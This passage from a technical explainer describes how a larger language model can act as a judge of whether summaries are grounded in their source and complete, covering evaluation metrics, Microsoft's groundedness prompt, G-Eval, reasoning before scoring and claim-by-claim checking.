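# Using a larger language model to check that summaries are grounded and complete

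## What is being checked, and by what

Large language models (LLMs) can summarise a long document in seconds, and hospitals have begun to use them to condense patient records. The summaries read smoothly even when they are wrong. To check one properly, a person also has to read the document, which takes up much of the time saved. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) puts the human effort at about ten minutes per summary. A second language model can do the check instead. It reads the document and the summary together and judges whether the document supports everything in the summary and whether anything important is missing. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The best judge that Croxford and colleagues tried took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary.

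The document, or set of documents, on which the summary should rest is the source. The model that writes the summary is the generator, and the model that reads both texts and returns a verdict or a score is the judge. Take an invented outage report as the source:

> A configuration change took the payment gateway down on 3 March, and 4,200 customers were charged twice. By 5 March, 3,900 had been refunded; the other 300 are still waiting. No card data was exposed.

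And suppose the generator turns it into this:

> A contractor's configuration change took down the payment gateway on 3 March. 4,200 customers were charged twice, and refunds have been issued. No card data was exposed.

The generator added the contractor, who appears nowhere in the source. The clause about refunds is a subtler problem. Refunds have gone out to 3,900 people, so the source supports the wording, but almost any reader will take it to mean all 4,200 customers. A support desk that relied on the summary would tell one of the remaining 300 that the money had already arrived. A judge that looked only for invented material would flag the contractor but miss the misleading clause about refunds.

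### Supported, true and complete

A summary is grounded if the source supports everything in it. Many papers call this property faithfulness. It depends only on the summary and the source, so a claim can be true but ungrounded, or grounded but false. If a summary of an outage report says a contractor made the configuration change, and nothing in the report supports that, the claim is ungrounded even if the generator guessed correctly. If the report's author miscounted and wrote that 4,200 customers paid twice when 4,600 did, a summary that repeats the 4,200 figure is grounded but wrong.

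Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles. In 77% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported, usually because the journalist knew something that the article did not contain, such as the year of an election. For summaries written by models of the time, the figure was between 73% and 79%, but over 90% of what the models added from outside the article was false. "Ungrounded" therefore covered both journalists' background knowledge and models' inventions.

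Maynez and colleagues held that a summary may add correct outside knowledge. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark with a stricter rule. It instructs every model to answer only from the supplied document, and marks a response as inaccurate if a single informative claim lacks support. The strict rule is practical because a judge needs only the document and the response to apply it. To decide whether a claim is true, the judge would have to establish facts from outside those texts, such as who made the configuration change.

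Wide knowledge does not make a model a careful summariser. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on answering from a document and on answering factual questions from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% with the document and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% with the document and 57.1% from memory.

Completeness is whether the summary contains what its reader needs from the source. In search engines, precision is the share of returned results that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant results that the engine returned. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, a guide to checking systems that answer from retrieved documents, describes groundedness as the precision aspect and completeness as the recall aspect. By one count, the outage summary makes six claims (the cause, the contractor, the date,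 the double charges, the refunds, the card data), and the source supports five, so precision is 83%. The source contains six facts, and the summary gives four in full, so recall is 67%. Someone who divided the sentences differently would get different numbers.

The analogy is weaker for recall. Groundedness is always checked against the source, but completeness depends on which facts matter, and an auditor and a customer would choose different ones. Microsoft's completeness check avoids this choice by comparing the response with a prewritten expected answer. A fresh summary has no such answer, so the judge has to use a list of key facts or decide for itself what is important.

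Completeness is worth checking because, in medicine at least, summaries omit information more often than they invent it. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had doctors review 100 summaries by GPT-4, now an old model. They found invented information in 42%, statements that contradicted the original note in 10%, and clinically relevant omissions in 47%. Only 33% had no errors. A physician then rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67, compared with 0.42 for inventions. Omissions were also more common in two other counts. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot in which 18% of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes had omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations, the usual word for invented content. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 12,999 sentences and, according to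 *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

Either score is easy to cheat. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always supports its own first sentence, so a system that copies only that sentence looks perfectly grounded. A system that copies the entire outage report gets a perfect completeness score. Precision and recall against the source therefore don't measure how well a summary condenses it, and a serious check also needs a length limit or a penalty for padding. *LexLattice* (2026), which tests systems that build summaries of legal texts out of copied passages, assumes groundedness and instead has its judge score how many of the points in a reference summary the copied text covers and how much of the copied text is relevant.

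The opposite trick is to say almost nothing specific. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons revenue fell and is told, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This response is fully grounded but useless. Their judges separately check whether a response addresses the request, and one that fails this check counts as inaccurate however well grounded it is.

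### From word overlap to prompted judges

For many years the standard way to score a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words and short word sequences that the summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE takes little compute and is a fair test of whether a summary is on topic, but it is a poor test of whether the source supports the summary's claims. For example, every word of "Card data was exposed" also appears in "No card data was exposed", though the two sentences contradict each other. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at only 0.16 to 0.20, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation.

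Entailment classifiers, which are comparatively small models trained to decide whether one passage follows from another, did better. The one that Maynez and colleagues built reached a correlation of 0.43. But FactCC, a well-known example, only labels each sentence as supported or unsupported. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) notes that it offers no gradation between a loose paraphrase and a fabrication. Jacovi and colleagues add that such classifiers either accept only short texts or cannot do the reasoning that some checks require. The refund clause requires such reasoning, because a checker has to connect it with the 300 people still waiting to see what is wrong with it.

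A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the source, the summary and instructions in ordinary language, and can return reasons with its verdict. The wording of the instructions matters a good deal. Vectara, a company that has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023, began with a purpose-built detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that it later added a prompted judge because of the limitations of existing detectors. Microsoft still lists ROUGE, an older measure, among its evaluators, alongside model-judged groundedness.

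The judge is often the larger of the two models, mainly because of cost. A firm that summarises every support ticket pays for the generator on every ticket, so it picks a cheap, fast one. The judge writes only a short verdict and may see only a sample of the tickets, and probably nobody else will catch a mistake it misses, so a stronger model can be worth its price. The generator can be far smaller than the judge. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), the generator has only 300 million parameters, and the judges are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those two large judges still disagreed. On the same 1,000 summaries, Claude reported hallucinations in 25.5% and GPT-5.2 in none. A judge also doesn't have to be the largest model available. The best judge in Croxford and colleagues' comparison was o3-mini, the small version of a bigger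 model.

### Putting numbers on a judge

Judges make mistakes, so they need checking too. Usually, people label a set of summaries as faulty or sound, run the judge on the same set and compare the results. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) work through such a comparison for 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a safety rule. Their judge A flags 196 responses, 63 of them correctly. The arithmetic is the same for faulty summaries as for safety violations.

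Sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that the judge flags, which for judge A is 63 of 83, or 76%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound summaries that it flags, 133 of 917, or 15%. Many papers instead report specificity, the share of sound summaries passed, which is 85%. Precision is the share of flagged summaries that are faulty, 63 of 196, or 32%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, so it is low if either is low. For judge A, it is 0.45.

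Collot and colleagues set judge A beside a more cautious judge B. The right-hand column adds a judge that passes everything.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| Precision of flags | 32% | 41% | no flags |
| Plain accuracy | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |

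Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, ranks the useless judge first because most items are sound, which is reason enough to distrust the metric. Accuracy and F1 both rank B above A, and only balanced accuracy ranks A higher. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and they are right for their purpose of comparing models. But someone who has to pay a person to investigate every flag might reasonably choose B.

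F1 can also mislead, because it depends on which class is the target. For judge A it is 0.45 if the target is faulty summaries and 0.91 if it is sound ones. The two FACTS papers treat sound responses as the target, so one of their F1 figures always looks flattering. They choose their judges by macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which for judge A would be 0.68.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. Given how often each of them says "abnormal", chance alone would produce 52% agreement, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Judge A also agrees with its human labels on 85% of items, but because faulty items are rare in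 that set, chance alone would produce 75% agreement, and kappa is only 0.38. The same raw agreement can hide very different skill, so readers need kappa as well as the percentage. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports both 93.1% agreement with physicians and a kappa of 0.852 for a judge of answers to surgical patients' questions.

For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the summaries rather than disagreement between the raters. If the summaries differ with a variance of 4 and the raters' disagreement adds 1, the intraclass correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. *Establishing reliable neural health measures in adult cochlear implant users* follows a convention in which values below 0.50 are poor and values from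 0.75 to 0.90 are good. Croxford and colleagues measured an intraclass correlation of 0.818 between o3-mini and clinicians, and 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, before they trained it for the task.

Kappa and the intraclass correlation measure consistency between raters and don't assume that either one is correct. If the human labels are careless, a judge can agree with them closely and still be wrong.

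### Three uses of a verdict

How accurate a judge must be depends on how its verdicts are used. Comparing models, as leaderboards do, requires the least accuracy. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0.61 for judge A. If one generator writes faulty summaries 10% of the time and another 20%, judge A would report about 21% and 27%. Both figures are much too high, but the order is right and more than half of the gap remains. This result assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both generators, so it doesn't hold if the judge favors one of them.

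Monitoring means scoring a random sample of live summaries every day or week and watching for changes, such as after an update to the generator. Here too a constant bias matters little, since a rise from 21% to 27% is worth investigating even if both figures are wrong. But the samples must be large enough. With 100 summaries in each, the difference between two samples has a standard error of about six points, so a six-point rise could easily be noise.

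The demanding use of a checker is to decide, as each summary is written, whether to show it to the reader, have the generator try again, or send it to a person first. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of stroke-treatment reports, suggests a similar approach, in which each statement gets a confidence score and the system flags or suppresses any that fall below a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold. Microsoft's groundedness check scores from 1 to 5 and by default passes anything that scores 3 or higher.

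Errors don't average out when each verdict is used on its own. On the set of 1,000, judge A would let through 20 of the 83 faulty summaries and hold back 133 sound ones. Two in three flags would be mistaken, and that proportion rises as faults get rarer. If the outage summary is among the 20, the support desk tells 300 people that their money has arrived, even though the judge ranks generators correctly.

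## Scoring a whole summary with one prompt

The simplest judge reads the source and the summary once and returns a single score. It needs no training, only a prompt that defines the quality being scored, describes each score and includes the two texts. Microsoft publishes a complete example in *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, a file in its open-source library for testing AI applications.

### Microsoft's groundedness prompt

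The prompt starts by describing the judge as an expert in evaluating responses who will receive a definition, some data and a list of tasks.

Groundedness is then defined as how faithfully a response keeps to the supplied material, "without introducing unsupported information or omitting critical details". The mention of omissions is surprising because Microsoft's documentation assigns those to its completeness check.

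The rubric has five levels, each with a title, a one-sentence definition and two short examples. In one set of examples, the source is a sentence about a company whose profits rose by 20% in the last quarter. The level 1 response is about playing soccer at weekends. The level 2 response is that profits fell by 20%. The level 3 response gives the correct rise but adds that an aggressive marketing strategy caused it. For levels 4 and 5, the source also mentions that this was the highest growth rate in the company's history, and only the level 5 response includes this detail.

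The source and the summary come next, under the labels CONTEXT and RESPONSE, and the tasks come last. The judge must first write a "ThoughtChain", which is brief reasoning that begins "Let's think step by step:", then a very short explanation, and finally a whole-number score. Each part goes between its own pair of tags so a program can pick out the score.

The library runs the judge at temperature 0, so the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of drawing one at random. This makes the score largely repeatable, but a repeatable score can still be wrong. The library also cuts off the judge's output at 800 tokens.

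Microsoft designed the prompt to work with any model, but warns that results vary between models and "can be especially poor when a smaller / local model is used". It reports testing and tuning the prompt only on GPT-4o, which is now old. Anyone who uses a different judge, even a much stronger one, should test it first.

### Two faults, one number

The outage summary has two faults. The mention of the contractor is an unsupported explanation attached to a true statement, much like Microsoft's marketing-strategy example, so it belongs at level 3. The refund clause omits the 300 customers who are still waiting, which fits level 4, though a stricter judge might call the clause a misrepresentation and choose level 2. The rubric has no rule for a summary that fits several levels, and the judge can return only one number. Suppose it returns 3.

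If the generator tries again, corrects the refunds and keeps the contractor, the score stays at 3, although the error that would have misled customers is gone. If it instead drops the contractor and keeps the refund clause, the score rises to 4, although that error is still there. The rubric treats every addition as worse than every omission, which is hard to defend in general. In the emergency-department study by Williams and colleagues, the physician who rated the errors found omissions more harmful on average than inventions.

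Combining groundedness and completeness in one score also makes averages ambiguous. If half of a day's summaries contain an invention and score 3, and the other half are perfect and score 5, the average is 4. The average is also 4 on a day when every summary scores 4 because it omits something essential.

With the default pass mark of 3 from Microsoft's cloud service, the published prompt would let the contractor through. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, the current guide to the cloud service, includes a sample result with a score of 4. The reason given is that the response is "well-grounded in the provided context without fabricating content", which doesn't explain why the score isn't 5.

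The published file contains a second version of the prompt, in which the levels have different meanings. The library uses this version whenever the developer passes in the user's request along with the source and the summary.

| Score | Source and summary only | User's request supplied as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated to the source | Unrelated to the request or the source |
| 2 | Contradicts or misrepresents the source | On the right topic, but doesn't answer the request |
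| 3 | Accurate, with unsupported additions | Tries to answer, but includes incorrect information |
| 4 | Leaves out essential details | Correct but incomplete |
| 5 | Fully supported and complete | Fully correct and complete |

A summary that wrongly reports that card data was exposed scores 2 under the first version because it contradicts the source. Under the second it scores 3, and Microsoft's own example of a 3 has a festival starting in July instead of June. With a pass mark of 3, the same false statement passes or fails depending only on whether the developer included a line such as "Summarise this report". Microsoft's guide to the cloud service recommends including the request because it improves scoring accuracy. Anyone who does so with the published prompt should raise the pass mark to 4.

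A developer can avoid this by giving each quality its own prompt and score. Microsoft offers a completeness evaluator in the same library, and another file, *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.cs*, covers relevance, truth and completeness under separate names. With two scores, correcting the refunds would raise completeness and removing the contractor would raise groundedness, so the developer could see which repair had worked. The judge has to read the source twice, which costs more. The developer also has to delete the words about omission from the groundedness definition, or one missing fact will lower both scores.

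The judge can instead give a yes-or-no answer. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025), a study of what happens inside models when they hallucinate, includes a prompt of this kind for labelling summaries. The judge decides whether the document alone supports the summary, and answers "False" if any information comes from elsewhere. It gives its explanation before its conclusion, and after a "False" it lists the exact unsupported words. For the outage summary, it should return "False" and list "A contractor's", which a person could check against the report in seconds. Microsoft's cloud service also has a yes-or-no check, Groundedness Pro, which uses a stricter definition than the 1-to-5 check.

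The yes/no question is easy to interpret because it concerns only one fault, but for the same reason it can miss the refund clause. An answer of "False" also doesn't show how bad a fault is, and longer summaries tend to contain more faults. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being unsupported, a summary with six claims would fail 11% of the time and one with thirty claims 45%. A reader comparing two generators by failure rate could therefore mistake the wordier one for the less careful one. Claim-by-claim checks, covered in the next section, avoid this problem by counting claims.

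### The size of the scale and the length of the rubric

One practical advantage of a numeric score over a yes or no is that whoever runs the system can change the pass mark without rewriting the prompt. However, there is only weak evidence for using a scale with as many points as possible.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. For the 25 news summaries among those items, it was much lower, at 0.582, 0.463 and 0.567. With so few summaries, the difference between the 0–5 and 0–100 results means little.

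On those summaries, the average model score was about half a point from the average human score on the 0–5 scale. The models could score this close to the human average and still miss much of what separated one summary from another. As a panel, the students were highly consistent on the summaries (0.930) and the models much less so (0.573), so the difficulty can't simply be that people disagree about what a good summary is.

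Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's scores agree when only the scale changes. On summaries, agreement was nearly complete for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.895, but only 0.597 for Mistral 7B, a small model. A weak judge may therefore judge the same summary differently when the scale changes.

Unlike the first experiment, a second one somewhat favors fine scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate how positive or how toxic sentences were. After conversion to a scale of 1 to 7, the average error was 0.44 points when the models had used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 when they had used 1–7 or −3 to 3. The worst choice was −3 to 3 for toxicity, where scores were 0.31 points too high on average, probably because the models treated the zero in the middle as "neutral". Neither experiment tested groundedness alone, and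 most of these differences are small. The safer lesson is to pick one scale and keep it, because a team that switches can't compare its scores from before and after the change.

Describing each level in detail also doesn't always help. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) gave judges three prompts of increasing length and compared their scores with human ratings on eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.414 with the human ratings when the prompt only asked it to judge quality. Naming the criterion, such as "coherence", raised that to 0.468, and adding a definition and a description of every score raised it only to 0.469. The same additions raised the correlation for Llama 3 8B, a small model, from 0.294 to 0.352, but lowered it for Phi-3 Medium from 0.367 to 0.334.

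A large model can already apply the word "coherent" fairly well, so a definition adds little. Microsoft's levels do need definitions, because no judge could infer that 3 stands for an addition and 4 for an omission. Any rubric that gives numbers an unusual meaning has to state that meaning.

Longer instructions can also change which mistakes a judge makes. In another part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the ten models mark 600 answers to hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in view. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and prompt length barely affected it. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt, but 52.4% with the longest, which had detailed instructions and worked examples. At the average accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600, so it would pass roughly 17 wrong answers with the short prompt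 and 11 with the long one, but it would reject more right answers with the long one. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, which matters when the judge's verdict decides whether a summary is blocked.

### G-Eval and the average over scores

Adding points to a scale doesn't help if the judge doesn't use them. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, found that one number tends to dominate a judge's scores, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that models usually return whole numbers even when prompted for decimals. As a result, many summaries tie. Their method, G-Eval, produces finer scores from the same judge.

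The developer first writes a short description of the task and the criterion, adds the heading "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. For coherence, the model wrote three steps: read the article and identify its main topic and key points, compare the summary with the article, and assign a score from 1 to 5. Because the steps depend only on the criterion, a developer can generate them once and reuse them for every summary. Bhayani recommends doing so in *G-Eval, Explained*, an engineer's guide to the method.

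For each summary, the judge then receives the criterion, the steps, the source, the summary and a form with the words "scores ONLY". Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, but they are instructions that the model writes before it sees any summary. The judge scores each summary without writing any reasoning about it. Bhayani suggests reading the steps when a score looks wrong, to find where the judge made its mistake. Reading them would reveal a bad procedure, but not how the judge missed the 300 unpaid customers. Microsoft's ThoughtChain is closer to what most people mean by a chain of thought, because the judge writes a new one for each summary.

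The last part of G-Eval is the scoring. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including the digits 1 to 5. G-Eval multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the judge gives the outage summary a 10% chance of a 2, a 60% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4. The score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. For another summary, the chances are 30%, 60% and 10%, so the score is 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.8. A judge that printed only its most likely score would give both summaries a 3.

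Researchers still use the technique. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o scores answers from 0 to 100 for how well they align with human values. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to 30 and a 40% probability to 40, the answer's score is 34.

An average makes sense only if the numbers measure more or less of one thing, but levels 2 to 4 of Microsoft's rubric describe different kinds of error. Suppose a judge assigns half the probability to level 2, because the refund clause may misrepresent the source, and half to level 4, because the clause may merely leave something out. The average is 3, the level for unsupported additions, even though the judge assigned that level no probability.

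Another practical obstacle is that many providers don't let customers see the token probabilities. GPT-4 didn't expose them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times on each summary at temperature 1 and estimated each score's probability from the share of runs that returned it. This requires 20 times as many judge calls, and the estimates can change only in steps of 5 percentage points.

The gains were modest. On SummEval, a standard collection of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human scores, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method. It reached 0.500 without the generated steps and 0.502 without the probabilities. The probabilities helped GPT-3.5 more, for which they were available, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. For consistency, SummEval's name for groundedness, removing the written description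 lowered GPT-4's correlation the most, from 0.507 to 0.421. Most of G-Eval's advantage over older methods therefore came from using a capable model with a clear description of the task.

### Whether reasoning first improves the verdict

A language model bases each token on the text before it, so an explanation written after the score can only justify that score. If the reasoning comes first, the judge can write that 300 of the 4,200 customers don't have their money and that the summary mentions no exceptions, then base the score on those findings. This is the argument for Microsoft's order, which puts the reasoning before the score, and it holds even if the written reasoning doesn't fully determine the score.

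Several experiments support the argument. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models, which users can set to answer directly or to reason first. They used RewardBench, where the judge must pick the better of two responses. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points, from about 79% to 90%, and took less than twice the computation. Giving the direct judge seven worked examples added 4.5 points but took eight times the computation. Combining several direct answers added less than one point and tripled the computation.

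Reasoning took the same model from 77% to 96% on mathematics and programming items, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat. On safety items, a detailed rubric without reasoning scored 95%, while reasoning without a rubric scored 88%. Jayarao and colleagues explain that judging safety means applying a policy, which the rubric contains. Judging groundedness requires both a rule for whether plausible background counts as unsupported and some arithmetic to see the problem with the refunds. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the hard chat and safety items even with reasoning, which supports Microsoft's warning about small judges.

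*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar result for consistency. When the researchers didn't let judges give an explanation before choosing between two answers, most became less consistent. On hard comparisons, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. This experiment didn't measure accuracy, though.

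The main opposing evidence comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of chat responses with human preferences. For each judge, they compared the most likely score with the probability-weighted average used in G-Eval, with and without reasoning. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. With averaged scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

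The reason appears to be that once the judge has written an argument for a 3, it puts nearly all of the probability on 3, so the average is hardly different from the printed score. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, reasoning cut the typical spread of its probabilities from 10% of the scale to 4%. A developer who combines G-Eval's averaging with Microsoft's ThoughtChain therefore gets little from the averaging.

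The harm was small for the strong judge and large for the weak ones. These are the accuracies on RewardBench when each response received its own score:

| Judge and method | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, likeliest score | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, average score | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, likeliest score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

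Reasoning still helps a little if the developer can see only GPT-4o's printed score. It also mostly helped when the judge saw both responses and had to name the better one. In that setup, the average accuracy of Prometheus-2 7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without reasoning.

The advantage of averaging may also shrink when the judge checks one summary at a time. When GPT-4o scored responses without reasoning, its most likely scores tied in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the average picked the right response in 72% of those ties. The test counts a tie as half a correct answer, so breaking ties added about 3.7 points, nearly all of the 4-point gain in the table. A check that passes or blocks a single summary has no ties to break. The average still allows a finer pass mark, such as 3.4, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether that catches more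 faulty summaries.

Those experiments used chat responses and preferences, but *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tests models on summaries. It compares reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, each with a similar model that answers directly. All the models scored SummEval summaries using G-Eval's prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between their scores and human scores for groundedness and relevance. In SummEval, relevance means the selection of important content, so it comes closest to completeness.

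| Reasoning model / direct model | Groundedness: reasoning | Groundedness: direct | Relevance: reasoning | Relevance: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 0.565 | 0.331 | 0.303 | 0.446 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.540 | 0.449 | 0.304 | 0.404 |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.322 | 0.437 |
| R1 Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.251 | 0.312 | 0.128 | 0.364 |
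| o3-mini (high effort) / GPT-4o-mini | 0.242 | 0.430 | 0.311 | 0.370 |

For groundedness, reasoning helped in two pairs and hurt in three. The R1 result deserves the most weight because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, whereas o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini are only presumed to be related. For relevance, the direct model did better in every pair. Reasoning may be more useful for groundedness because the judge can look for each statement in the source, one at a time, while deciding what matters most in an article is harder to break into steps. But the two Llama pairs don't fit this explanation for groundedness, and all of these models are old.

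The o3-mini model agreed best with clinicians in Croxford and colleagues' study of medical summaries, but it ranks near the bottom for groundedness in this table, so it is risky to choose a judge by its reputation.

A pass/fail check for groundedness should probably include brief reasoning, particularly if the judge is small or the sources are full of figures. The reasoning costs little to generate, and it shows a person reviewing a flag what error the judge reported. For a score of overall quality or relevance, a direct answer averaged over the probabilities of the possible scores may be just as good or better. Microsoft's cloud service accepts both reasoning and non-reasoning models as groundedness judges, with a setting for reasoning models, so a team can compare the two on the same labelled summaries.

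So far, a judge that already does some reasoning doesn't seem to improve by doing more. o3-mini has three effort settings, and its correlation for groundedness was 0.237 at the lowest and 0.242 at the highest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium effort in ten newer models on the correct-or-incorrect task, and average accuracy changed by 0.1 points. That test was easier than checking a summary because the judge was given the right answer. The labels also came mostly from the judges' own majority, which makes differences between judges harder to detect. Low effort still includes some reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a judge can do without it.

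The effort settings were equally accurate but didn't always produce the same verdicts. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, changing only the effort setting reversed 13.5% of the verdicts. Some of these reversals may be the variation any judge shows between runs. Either way, a team that lowers the effort to save money may block about as many summaries as before, but some of the borderline ones that get through will be different.

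## Checking a summary claim by claim

One way to score a summary is to split it into claims, check each one against the source and combine the verdicts. The score then comes with a list of the claims that failed. Scoring the outage summary as a whole wouldn't show whether the contractor or the refunds lowered the score.

Two methods from 2023 made this approach popular. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, splits model-written biographies into "atomic facts" and checks them against Wikipedia. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, describe an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, checks an answer's claims against those documents, which is closer to checking a summary against its source. Both methods calculate the same fraction:

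score = supported claims / all claims

This is the precision defined in the first section, except that a language model does the splitting and counting. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's splitter works only for biographies, so later methods use their own.

### From summary to score

The splitter's prompt can be short. In *MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to write summaries in stages, the prompt asks for a list of complete sentences that each state one fact. The splitter must replace pronouns such as "it" with explicit nouns and keep all the information. A cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, does the splitting, and a stronger one, such as GPT-4.1, checks the claims in batches.

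Replacing the pronouns matters because the checker may receive a claim without the sentences around it. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared methods for splitting text into claims, using 635 sentences for which people had written out the facts. Models did worse when they didn't rewrite claims to make sense on their own, and doing this as a separate step worked better than asking the model to do it silently. Models also did better when they split one sentence at a time instead of a whole response.

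Next, the judge needs the relevant part of the source. It can read the whole outage report for every claim, but when the source is long, a search program usually picks out a few passages. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger retrieved ten passages for each claim in their tests on biographies. The judge then decides whether the passages support the claim. *CLATTER* (2025) instead has one model list the claims, find evidence for or against each, label them and combine the labels, all in a single piece of reasoning.

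For the outage summary, the result might look like this:

| Claim | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration change took down the payment gateway | The same statement | Supported |
| A contractor made the configuration change | Nothing about who made it | Unsupported |
| The payment gateway went down on 3 March | The same date | Supported |
| 4,200 customers were charged twice | The same number | Supported |
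| Refunds have been issued | Refunds for 3,900 customers, with 300 still waiting | Disputed |
| No card data was exposed | The same statement | Supported |

The score is 5/6, or 83%, if the judge marks the refund claim as supported and 4/6, or 67%, if it doesn't. The splitter's wording may determine which. "Refunds have been issued" is hard to check on its own, so the splitter has to add who received them. The source supports "Some of the customers who paid twice have received refunds" but contradicts "The 4,200 customers who paid twice have received refunds". The second version is closer to what a reader would understand, so a team that wants the judge to catch such clauses should use the splitter's prompt to tell it to write each claim as a reader would understand it.

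The total number of claims also depends on the splitter. If it kept the first sentence as one claim, the outage summary would have four claims and score 75% or 50%. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger ran three real splitters on the same 200 GPT-4 answers. RefChecker, which reduces text to triples of subject, relation and object, produced 5,198 claims, while VeriScore, which writes full sentences, produced 10,686. A score of 83% from one splitter therefore can't be compared with 83% from another.

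### Combining the verdicts

The fraction of supported claims gives every claim equal weight. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, and all are supported except one, which reports a leak of card data that never happened. It scores 95%. Another summary of the same length includes two unsupported but harmless details, such as the day of the week, and scores 90%. The summary with the dangerous error ranks higher, and both would meet a pass mark of 90%.

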